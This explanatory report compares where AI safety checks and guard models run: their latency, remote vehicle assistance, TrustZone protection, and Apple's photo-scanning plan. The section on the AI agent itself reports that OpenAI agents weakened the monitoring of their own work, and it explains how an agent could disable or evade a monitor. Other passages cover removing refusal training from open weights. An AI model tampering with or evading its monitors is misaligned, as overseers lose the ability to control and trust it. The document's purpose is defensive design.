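In 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the speed of guard models in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested. Each guard received the same 450 prompts, 150 from each of three test sets, after 20 warm-up requests that didn't count. Artificial Analysis ran every guard except OpenAI's moderation service on powerful data-centre chips and timed each one on the machine running it, so the results leave out network time. They also leave out queueing, because each guard handled one prompt at a time. Artificial Analysis could reach OpenAI's service only over the internet, so that service's time isn't comparable with the others.

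The computation for a safety check can take less than a tenth of a second, not counting network time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) timed guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 50 to 90 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card. A probe that reused the main model's internal numbers added only about 4 milliseconds. A complete pipeline can be slower. NVIDIA reports that the first layer of its guardrail software adds about half a second on average and that further layers add little.

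The network adds more delay, but not necessarily much. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites tests in which a 4G connection averaged 82 ms during city driving, and another US measurement as high as 358 ms. Even if 358 ms covers only one direction, a server guard that takes 90 ms could return its verdict in about 0.8 seconds if there is no queue.

A phone can take longer than that without using the network. Meta's 440 MB guard took up to 2.5 seconds to begin its verdict on an ordinary phone processor. A guard of this kind has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, and phone processors do this slowly. Cruz Filho and colleagues note that guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds on ordinary computer processors and need a graphics chip to run at a usable speed.

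Newer phones also have accelerators, chips designed for neural networks. *MobileGrail* used one to run its guard, which checks each action that a phone assistant proposes. The guard used 4-bit weights and wrote short reasons, and its median check took 4.7 seconds. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, queried from the same phone, took 5.1 seconds including the network. The phone's guard was slightly faster, but it blocked only 71 per cent of the actions that committed a violation, compared with over 95 per cent for Gemini. It also interrupted 14 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 8 per cent for Gemini.

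Most of that time was probably computation in both cases. Another cloud model, Kimi-K2.6, took a median of 25 seconds on the same task, so the choice of model affected the delay far more than the network did. Gemini also received longer instructions than the phone guard, which may have slowed it somewhat. Checking every step of a ten-step task would add more than 45 seconds.

*MobileGrail*'s guard had to process screenshots and generate an explanation of its verdict. A text guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" should finish much sooner on the same chip.

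Very small classifiers are already fast on a phone. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) timed the ones that Apple devices use to sort text messages. The main classifier took about a third of a second to load the first time, then 13 ms to process an ordinary message. A fraudulent message took 31 ms, or 52 ms when an attacker had inserted invisible characters.

| Check | Where it ran | Time |
|---|---|---|
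| Apple's main message classifier | Apple device | 13 to 52 ms |
| Chen's guard, 0.3 billion parameters | Server chip | 22 ms |
| Guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Gaming graphics card | 50 to 90 ms |
| Nakka and colleagues' filter, 15 million parameters | Phone | 135 ms |
| Meta's 440 MB guard, 1 billion parameters before pruning | Phone processor | Up to 2.5 seconds to begin |
| *MobileGrail*'s guard, 2 billion parameters | Phone accelerator | 4.7 seconds |
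| Gemini 3.8 Flash, same task as *MobileGrail* | Cloud, including network | 5.1 seconds |

The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be a ranking, but it suggests that a designer who cared only about speed would run a small classifier on the phone and, on many current phones, send anything that needs a billion-parameter guard to a server. Chen found that the server guard's time also varied little, with 95 per cent of checks finishing within 23.4 ms, so most of the variation in a user's wait would come from the network and the queue.

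### Checking text as it appears

An input check often adds no noticeable delay because it can run beside the main model. The model starts working on the prompt while the guard examines it, and the app holds back the answer until the guard has finished. If the guard takes 90 ms and the model needs 400 ms to produce its first word, the user waits no longer than without the check. Some computing is wasted when the guard blocks the prompt. An agent can also prepare its next action during a check, but it shouldn't make a payment before it has the result.

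The delay from output checks is harder to hide. As *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains, a service that shows text as the model writes it can either hold the response back until a check finishes or show words that the check may later reject. Anthropic's output classifier takes the second approach, and *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents another monitor that can stop a response midway.

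*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a buffer holds back one sentence at a time. While a guard checks a sentence, the main model writes the next one into the buffer, where the user can't see it. The user sees each sentence once the guard approves it, and the service stops the response if the guard rejects one.

The delay was estimated by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. Each check took 36 ms. If the model paused for every check, the user would wait an extra 576 ms in total. When the checks ran while the model kept writing, the extra delay fell to 36 ms, because each check finished before the model had written the next piece. The delay rose to about 100 ms when the model wrote 320 tokens a second, slightly too fast for the checks to keep up.

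Users notice the wait for the first words as well as the total delay. At 40 tokens a second, a response of this length takes 4 seconds to write. Checking it once at the end adds only 36 ms, but the user sees an empty screen for those 4 seconds. With the sentence buffer, the first words appear after about 0.3 seconds.

The same arrangement could make a remote output check practical for a model on a phone. Suppose the phone writes 40 tokens a second, and each check takes 36 ms on the server plus 200 ms on the network. Pausing for a check after every sentence would add 3.8 seconds in total. If the phone kept writing during the checks, they would add only about a quarter of a second at the end, because each sentence takes 250 ms to write and each check would finish just before the next sentence was ready. On a poor connection, the checks would take longer and the text would stutter.

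Judging part of a response is harder than judging all of it. Yu and colleagues report that their guard detected 90.5 per cent of unsafe responses within two sentences, but it also wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of safe ones at some point. Checking more often to reduce delay may increase false positives, because each check gives the guard another chance to be wrong. If its errors were independent, a guard that wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of sentences would interrupt nearly 8 per cent of safe 16-sentence responses.

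### What the car companies disclosed

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how much time passes between a vehicle's request and a person's response, and between that response and the vehicle's action. Most answers covered only the time data takes to cross the network. The table gives the one-way figures published by Markey's office and the distance a car covers in that time at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second).

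| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100 to 140 ms | 1.3 to 1.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| Motional, from car to staff | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, from staff to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
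| Aurora and Tesla | None given | – |

A car whose data takes 300 ms to arrive has therefore moved about 4 metres before the remote person sees the scene, and further before any reply arrives. Only Motional gave figures for both directions. They add up to 380 ms, in which the car travels about 5 metres. Doubling the other companies' figures to estimate the round trip could be misleading, because a car usually sends video but receives only a short instruction.

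Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues in its letter that the network route matters much more, since its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. The office points out that Waymo's overseas latency is two thirds higher than its American latency.

Distance probably explains at least half of Waymo's extra 100 ms. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so crossing the roughly 11,000 km from California to the Philippines adds at least 55 ms. A distance of 1,000 miles adds only 8 ms, which would be too little to show up in rounded figures.

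### Remote driving and remote advice

Markey's office cites a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues for its statement that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous. Participants drove with latencies of 0, 150 and 300 ms in tasks such as parking and steering around traffic cones. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 150 ms did no significant harm, while 300 ms clearly worsened driving in complex tasks. In simpler or slower tasks, people often coped with 300 ms. These results are a good reason for caution, but they don't support a word as strong as "dangerous".

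In their own simulator study, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues added 100 or 300 ms of delay for 25 drivers. The crash rate with 300 ms was 2.3 times the rate with 100 ms, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. Drivers also made more steering corrections. With clear video, their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the speed with no added delay.

These results can't confirm or refute a limit of 300 ms, because the simulator took 413 ms to show the effect of turning the wheel, which put every participant above that limit from the start. That delay also shows why the companies' figures look better than they would in a driving test. A one-way network figure leaves out the return journey and may also leave out the time that cameras, video compression and screens need.

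The network can be a small part of the delay in remote driving. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a system in which 4G added a median of 36 ms compared with a cable, and the complete path from camera to screen took 150 to 200 ms. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the car took up to 750 ms to respond to steering commands, largely because of its own control system. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h.

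Evidence is mixed on whether variable delays are worse than stable ones. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier and colleagues found that variable delays didn't consistently worsen driving.

This evidence applies most directly to Tesla, which lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Tesla says its system checks the connection quality before accepting commands, but without a latency figure, outsiders can't judge how strict that check is.

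Remote advice is different because the car still does its own braking and steering. Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges, so they travel much less far while waiting than a car at 30 mph would. Waymo says the average time from request to advice, including the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds". If that means 3 seconds and each direction takes 150 ms, the network accounts for only a tenth of the wait.

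A slow answer from a remote server can be out of date by the time it arrives. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers 2 metres in 300 ms and 20 metres in 3 seconds. The car may reject a path that is no longer clear, but the school-bus case in Austin suggests it can't always correct a wrong answer about what a scene means. Nobody has established that delay played a part in that case.

Interiano gave no latency figure for Aurora's trucks, arguing that a late or missing answer shouldn't affect their safety. The trucks can pull over without help, which is a good reason to treat remote advice differently from remote driving. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, is less willing to accept the distinction and accuses Waymo of carefully wording its statements to avoid the question of whether its remote staff are in effect drivers.

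Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote advice dangerous. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for latency between vehicles and remote staff. A limit on network time alone would not cover the time spent in the queue or the time an agent needs to understand the scene, which together probably make up most of the wait.

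## Who can switch off or alter a check

A fast and accurate check is useless if the person it should stop can turn it off. Google's scam warning protects the phone's owner, who has little reason to tamper with it, so an ordinary switch in the settings is enough. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon needs much stronger defences, because it restrains the owner, who has the device and can spend weeks trying to get round the filter.

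You can't tell who controls a check from where it runs. Waymo owns its cars and writes their software, so a passenger can't alter the collision checks even though those checks run in the car. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server controls every check on that server.

Sometimes the person who controls the settings isn't the person who uses the phone. With Apple's nudity warning, a parent sets the passcode on a child's phone, which is probably enough to stop most young children from changing the settings. The UK's planned blocking would have to withstand attempts by every 16-year-old who wants to remove it, and teenagers share methods that work with each other.

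### The user

Even a check that protects the owner should be somewhat hard for the owner to switch off, because a fraudster on the phone may talk them into doing so. A phone could prevent users from disabling its scam warning during a call from an unknown number. This would barely inconvenience honest users, who could change the setting after hanging up.

Checks that restrain the user are much harder to protect on the user's own machine. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusal training. Users can also trivially disable filters outside the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

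There are still good reasons to supply a guard model alongside downloadable weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it prevents accidental misuse and deters people with little skill. It also gives other developers a starting point for their own safety systems. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

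Most phone owners never alter the files of the built-in model, so the filters around Apple's local model restrain the people who use it. But anyone can avoid those filters by installing an app that runs a different model. A strict local filter therefore does little to stop a determined person, while developers of harmless apps, such as a camping app, still have to handle its false positives. Phone makers would do better to aim local filters at accidental harm and leave requests for dangerous expertise to the checks on servers that run the most capable models.

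Some people weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A company that trains a downloaded model on its customer-service records could do this without noticing, so it should test the adapted version instead of relying on the original developer's results.

### Strong models that anyone can download

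Open weights give customers control of an AI's safety checks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company released the weights in late October 2026. Amazon (2026) followed with Ergo on 1 December, and said customers had told it that open weights put them "in control of their AI".

These models are strong. On Amazon's private software engineering test, Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, completed 55 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5, a current closed model, completed 85 per cent. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model in Amazon's comparison. The gap is much wider on very long tasks, where Ergo scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73 per cent. These tests measure useful work,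 so they are only a rough guide to how much harm each model could help someone do.

This changes who can run a powerful server, but it doesn't put a trillion-parameter model on a phone. At 4 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would take up about 500 GB, roughly 250 times what a phone app can count on. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and modifying them takes a lot of computing and expertise. They also warn that one such group can publish an altered copy for everyone else, so the expertise may matter less over time than it does at release.

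Downloadable models weaken the case for server-side checks in one respect, because a filter on Anthropic's servers can deny people only what they couldn't get from a model they download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that closed models lead open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If the lead stays that short, a server check on any particular ability provides months of protection. That time may be valuable, for example if software makers use it to fix security flaws.

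A developer cannot recall released weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but users would not have to install it.

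The important decisions therefore come before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate what a model could do with its safeguards removed, and treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They cite evidence that the difference between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions grows with a model's size. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a deliberately altered version before release.

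Developers can also release a model in stages, which lets them respond to problems while they still control access. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Mistral first offered Large 4 through its own interface and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That is a short time to find flaws, since Mistral cannot withdraw the model after releasing its weights.

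### Safeguards built to survive modification

If a safeguard has to be distributed with the weights, it should be hard to remove. Researchers have tried many ways of training a finished model to resist later changes, with discouraging results so far. Casper and colleagues found that developers of these defences often report resistance to further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams tested the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights). Enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of it.

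A more promising approach is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. A check against a list of suspicious terms cleared more than 90 per cent of documents, and a small classifier could then examine the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

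The filtered models did poorly on a test of knowledge related to biological threats, and kept doing poorly through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this training as the best earlier methods in the comparison. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

False positives do less harm in a filter for training data than in one that users encounter, because they don't cause refusals. In the main phase of training, the team used only the word list and discarded 8.4 per cent of all documents, many of them harmless. The model may know less ordinary biology as a result.

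O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They suspect that good training material on the forbidden subject would be harder to obtain than computing power, but they didn't test this. Their models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and the test used multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They think the details of the method may matter a lot.

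Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given, such as a document found by a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the forbidden subject, helped with this, but no combination of defences in the study withstood every test.

Filtering training data probably won't help with most of what phone filters screen for. Filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models harder to misuse, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because insulting somebody takes no special knowledge. Designing a pathogen, however, takes precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model never trained on them lacks the ability. If the researchers are right, data filtering can protect against a few kinds of expert misuse, but harassment or fraud will still need a check that runs while people use the model.

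Other methods would keep the user from ever holding a complete, readable model. A developer could run some of the model's layers on the phone and the rest on a server, so that the phone can't produce an answer alone. The phone and server would have to communicate for every token, so a round trip of 100 milliseconds would limit the model to 10 tokens a second. Casper and colleagues also say nobody yet knows how well the hidden layers would resist reconstruction. Another method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but current tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. A developer could also lock a model to approved chips. Tse and colleagues call hardware and encryption methods promising but note that no one has demonstrated them on the largest models.

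### Malware and the phone's hardware

Malware is a different problem because the owner and the phone's maker both want to stop it. A malicious app might try to suppress a fraud warning or approve a payment that the owner never saw. Phones normally prevent one app from altering another, so the serious danger is malware that takes over the operating system and could then hide any warning the system displays.

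Secure boot is the first defence. When the phone starts, code built into the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it, and each piece verifies the one after it. If malware has changed the operating system's files, the signatures no longer match and the phone can refuse to start. Secure boot can't prevent an attack on software that is already running, though restarting may remove the intruder.

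App attestation extends this assurance to a server. The server sends the phone a random number, and the phone returns it in a message signed with a key that its hardware protects. The message identifies the requesting app and may also show whether the app and the operating system are unmodified. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old message. A bank's server could use this to reject payments from an altered app whose confirmation screen no longer works.

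Attestation is only enforceable when the phone needs something from the server, so a local model that answers without a connection doesn't have to prove anything. A valid proof also doesn't show what the user intends, since a person can type a harmful request into a genuine app.

Hardware that protects the owner from malware can also stop the owner from changing what the maker chose. If a bank accepts only phones with approved software, someone who installs a different operating system may lose access, even if that system is safer. Restricting the owner in this way is hard to justify for a scam warning, but it is the purpose of a check meant to restrain the owner.

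### A language model inside TrustZone

Developers can also encrypt the weights they store on a phone, but encryption alone gives limited protection. The phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that most mobile apps don't encrypt their models.

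TZ-LLM runs the whole model in TrustZone, a trusted execution environment common in phones with Arm processors. TrustZone splits the machine into an ordinary side, which runs Android or a similar system and its apps, and a protected side, which runs a much smaller operating system. The hardware blocks the ordinary side from reading protected memory. TZ-LLM keeps the weights encrypted in storage, and only the protected system can obtain the key and give it to the program that runs the model.

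Language models are awkward to run this way because they are so large. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 GB at 8 bits each, too much for a phone to set aside permanently. But loading it on demand in the obvious way delayed the first word by 11.6 seconds. Part of the delay came from moving other apps' data to make room, because protected memory had to form one continuous block.

Wang and colleagues reduced the delay by having TZ-LLM start calculating with the model's first layers while it fetches and decrypts later ones. This is possible because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. If the phone has spare memory afterwards, the system keeps the first layers loaded so the next answer can begin sooner.

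The model also needs the phone's accelerator, which apps on the ordinary side use too. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Moving the accelerator's entire control software to the protected side would have added an estimated 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw. TZ-LLM moves only about 1,000 lines, enough to start a protected job and receive the result. The ordinary side still schedules the jobs, and the protected side verifies that each one is genuine and in the right order.

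The team tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on a small development board. The table compares TZ-LLM with three alternatives on realistic tasks.

| Compared with | Time to first word | Speed of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple protected version, without the accelerator | 76 to 91% shorter | 1 to 23% faster |
| Unprotected model, loaded from storage each time | 5 to 28% longer | 1 to 5% slower |
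| Unprotected model, already in memory, longer prompts | 8 to 21% longer | 1 to 5% slower |

On short chat prompts, where loading takes up most of the wait, the overhead compared with a model already in memory was 2.5 to 3.7 times. Other programs ran up to 6.7 per cent slower while the model was loading. A guard model should suit this arrangement better than a chatbot. Meta's 440 MB guard, for instance, might be small enough to stay in protected memory all the time, which would avoid the loading delay.

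TZ-LLM is designed to keep a model's weights secret, which doesn't guarantee that a safety check runs. The ordinary operating system starts every request, reads the encrypted files and decides when the protected program gets processor time. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that merely stop the model, which is reasonable for secrecy because a model that isn't running leaks nothing. But a safety check fails if it doesn't run, and an attacker who controls the operating system could leave the check intact and never run it.

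A designer can guarantee the check only by making something the attacker wants depend on it. For example, the protected side could hold the key that signs payments and sign each payment only after the check has approved it. The protected side could also run both the main model and its guard, and release an answer only after the guard has approved it. The owner could still stop the whole system but couldn't get an unchecked answer from that model. Wang and colleagues didn't test an arrangement like this. The protected side would need room for both models, and the owner could still switch to a different model with no guard.

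TZ-LLM protects better against malware than against a phone's owner with the right equipment. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the memory chips from their threat model. Such attacks require opening the phone, which an owner can do but malware can't.

### The operator's own staff

Moving a check from a device to a server transfers control of it from the user to the company's staff. An engineer with enough access could raise a filter's threshold, exempt an account or delete the record of either change. Someone who copied the model's weights would do more lasting damage, because the company's server checks would have no effect on the stolen copy.

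Insiders sometimes make unauthorised changes to AI systems. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations for some hours. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions had bypassed the company's code review. Somebody with similar access could also alter a safety filter. The usual precautions are to require a second person's approval for every change and to keep the logs where the people who make changes can't edit them. Users mostly have to trust that a company takes these precautions, although attestation lets outsiders verify some of the software on sealed cloud services such as Apple's.

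Honest mistakes are probably more common than sabotage. For example, an apparent jailbreak of Anthropic's prototype turned out to be a programming error. An accidental disconnection of a filter can go unnoticed for a long time, since a lack of flags could also mean that there were no harmful requests. A company can catch this by regularly sending known harmful prompts through the same public routes its customers use, including the developer interface, and confirming that the filter blocks them.

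Some companies also sell customers the ability to train a hosted model on their own data. Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's refusal training, even though the customer never receives the weights. Separate filters on the server would still apply, which is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone.

The most serious weakness of running a check on a server is that one wrong setting, or one intruder with an administrator's password, can disable it for every user at once, whereas a person who tampers with a phone normally affects only that phone. The faulty GPT-4o update was a central mistake of this kind, but OpenAI could also correct it centrally.

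Devices that all take updates from the same company have this problem too. Waymo's August 2025 software release sent the same school-bus fault to thousands of cars. An attacker who controlled a phone maker's update system, including its software-signing keys, could alter the checks on every phone that installed the next version. Releasing each change to a small share of users first limits the damage in both cases, but it delays urgent fixes for everyone else.

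Checks meant to restrain users are still clearly better placed on the server. A company can vet and watch the few hundred people who might have access to a filter, but it can't do that with a billion phone owners. Someone who worries mainly about the company may reasonably prefer a check on their own device, particularly if they can inspect it and refuse updates.

### The AI agent itself

An agent that can edit files and run programs may be able to change the software that monitors it. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its own agents had weakened the monitoring of their work. A monitor should therefore run where the agent cannot change it.

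An agent should not be able to switch off or alter the checks on it. Refusal training alone can't ensure this, because it is part of the agent. A separate monitor may not ensure it either, because if the monitor runs under the same user account as the agent, the agent may be able to stop it or edit its settings. On a phone, the operating system can run the agent as an ordinary app and keep the monitor, with its settings and records, where apps can't write. The rule that an assistant must ask before it buys anything should also be stored there, not in the assistant's own instructions.

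Running a monitor on a remote server only partly protects it from the agent it checks. An agent on a phone can't alter the monitor, but it can evade it by choosing which records to send, so the phone's operating system should collect the records instead. In a data centre, an agent that maintains the company's software may have passwords for the machines that run its monitor. The monitor then needs separate passwords, and a person should approve any change to it, including changes the agent proposes as routine maintenance.

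A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it can read. Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their monitors examine a model's full reasoning or only its final output, because a model could plan something harmful while its visible answers look harmless. An operating system that monitors a cloud-based agent on a phone may see only the taps and messages, since the reasoning happens on the server. The system can still block a payment, but the company that runs the model can more easily find out why the agent tried to make it.

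## Who sees the data a check reads

A monitor that can read more data usually catches more, but whoever receives its findings also learns more about the people it watches. Companies often respond to this privacy concern by promising that a check runs "on-device". People take that phrase to mean two different things: that the user's own hardware examines the content, and that nobody else learns the result. But a phone can examine a photo locally and still report what it found to someone else.

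### A filter for personal details

*Where should the AI actually run?* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) starts with an AI app whose users may type in names, addresses or phone numbers that the developer doesn't want to reach the language model. A filter on the developer's server can remove these details before the message goes to the company that runs the model, but the developer still receives them because the original message reaches its server first.

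If the same filter runs in the user's browser instead, the browser replaces the phone number with a placeholder and sends only the edited message. Hoeijmakers found a small model, Redact from Desert Ant Labs, that does this in web pages and phone apps.

When the filter replaces a phone number with a placeholder, the placeholder still shows that the message contained one, and the rest of the text may identify the writer. The filter can also miss personal details, so Hoeijmakers thinks safeguards on the server may still be necessary. The developer also supplies the filter's code and, on a website, can change it before the next time the page loads.

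The table separates where a check examines content from who learns the result.

| | Only the user learns the result | The company can learn the result |
|---|---|---|
| The phone examines the content | Apple's nudity warning for children | Apple's 2021 plan to find known abuse images |
| A server examines the content | A filter on a server that its operator can't look into | DoorDash's chat filter |

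Client-side scanning causes most controversy when a phone examines private content and tells somebody else what it found.

### Apple's plan for known abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for child sexual abuse images among photos stored in iCloud. Most companies search for such images on their own servers. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) proposed to check each photo on the phone instead, just before upload.

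The comparison used a perceptual hash, a short number calculated from a picture. The number stays the same when somebody crops, resizes or slightly alters the picture. Apple's version, NeuralHash, could tell that two files showed the same picture, but it couldn't recognise abuse in a picture that nobody had catalogued.

Apple couldn't build the list of hashes itself because US law doesn't let it hold the images. Child-safety organisations would supply the hashes, and Apple would keep only those that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently. It would then encrypt the list and include the same one in the operating system of every phone worldwide.

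The phone would compare its photos with the list through private set intersection, a method for finding matches between two sets of data without revealing the rest of either set. The phone would do its part of the calculation but couldn't read the answer. It would put the encrypted answer and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", then upload the voucher with the original photo.

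Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account had passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. This limit relied on threshold secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is another point on the line. One share reveals nothing, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere, but two shares fix the line and reveal the secret. A curve that takes 30 points to fix gives a threshold of 30. Phones would also upload some fake vouchers so Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

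Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. The user could appeal.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million harmless photos and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To choose the threshold, Apple (2021) assumed a higher rate of one false match per million photos and aimed to flag fewer than one innocent account in a trillion. Apple described this margin as "two orders of magnitude", although one in a million is only about 33 times higher than three in 100 million.

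The threshold was still very cautious. At one error per million, an account with 5 million photos would average five false matches. If the errors were independent, its chance of reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion. This calculation covers only accidental matches, but someone could also try to craft harmless-looking pictures that match the list and send them to an enemy. Apple's human reviewers were supposed to catch that.

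### The dispute over the plan

Apple mainly argued that its plan exposed less data than the usual method, in which a company searches photos on its servers and has to be able to read all of them. Under Apple's plan, the company would learn nothing from the matching process about accounts below the threshold, and above it the company could open only the vouchers for matching photos. Users who didn't want the comparison could turn off iCloud Photos. More generally, supporters of client-side scanning argue that it lets the police investigate serious crimes without weakening encryption.

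Child-protection groups also point out that these pictures record real crimes and that the victims have to live with the pictures being circulated. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation argued in November 2025 that companies already match known images successfully and can do so without invading privacy.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues against scanning on users' own devices. Its 14 authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. The paper's first objection is that this kind of scanning acts against the device's owner, whereas antivirus software searches a device to protect its owner.

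The main concern in "Bugs in Our Pockets", a paper on client-side scanning, is that the scanning could expand. A phone that compares hashes cannot tell what the listed pictures show, so the same software could search for a banned political cartoon. Only a policy decision would prevent that, and a software update could extend the search from photos to messages or recordings. The paper calls client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", because it searches everyone's content without suspicion. It can also reach files that people have stored but never sent.

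Abelson and colleagues also consider the scanner a security risk. Most phones have undiscovered flaws, and an intruder who took over the scanner would gain a tool built for searching private files. That intruder could be anyone from a hostile government to the user's partner. Someone who knows how the matching works can also alter pictures to avoid it, so the scanner may miss the most careful criminals.

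Apple's plan partly addressed several of these objections. Requiring each entry on the list to come from two organisations under different governments would stop one government from quietly adding a cartoon, and Apple's reviewers would see that the cartoon wasn't child abuse. Apple also promised to publish a fingerprint of the list with each release, so outsiders could check that every phone had the same list.

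But these safeguards depended on Apple's freedom to keep them. Two governments could cooperate, or one large country could pass a law requiring a different list and different reviewers. Scanning on a server has the same weakness, and a company can change a server's list without anyone outside noticing. The important difference is that a server can search only what people upload, while software on the phone could search everything on it. Apple limited its scanner to photos on their way to iCloud, but the technology did not require that limit.

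Rijo recounts that Apple paused the plan in September 2021, a month after announcing it, and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned the plan. In 2023 Apple's Erik Neuenschwander explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group that campaigns for such scanning. He wrote that searching everyone's stored photos would create new openings for thieves and could lead to wider surveillance, an argument similar to the critics'.

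Abelson and colleagues distinguish between private and public spaces rather than between phones and servers. They would treat a private online backup like a laptop's internal storage, and a blog as public even if its owner hosts it at home. Apple's plan to check iCloud files shared with "anyone with the link" fits that distinction fairly well.

### A million false alarms

Scale matters even when a check is accurate. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless pictures and examines a billion of them:

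1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 false alarms

Suppose the same traffic also contains 10,000 prohibited pictures and the check catches 90 per cent of them, or 9,000. More than 99 per cent of its flags would then be false. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each false alarm would need about 2,800 hours.

When a check wrongly flags pictures on a million phones and only shows a warning, each owner dismisses a message they didn't need. If the phones report to a company instead, strangers look at a million private pictures, probably including many family photos of small children in the bath.

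The false-positive rate depends heavily on what the check looks for. At the rate Apple measured, NeuralHash would produce 30 false matches in a billion photos, and even at the higher rate Apple assumed, it would produce only 1,000. A classifier that looks for new abuse images, or for an adult grooming a child in a chat, has to judge material that no one has catalogued. Its false-positive rate is likely to be far higher, since even good guard models wrongly flag several per cent of harmless prompts in some tests.

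### The European Union's proposal

That difference is central to the EU's long argument over detecting child abuse in private messages. Critics call both of the laws involved "Chat Control".

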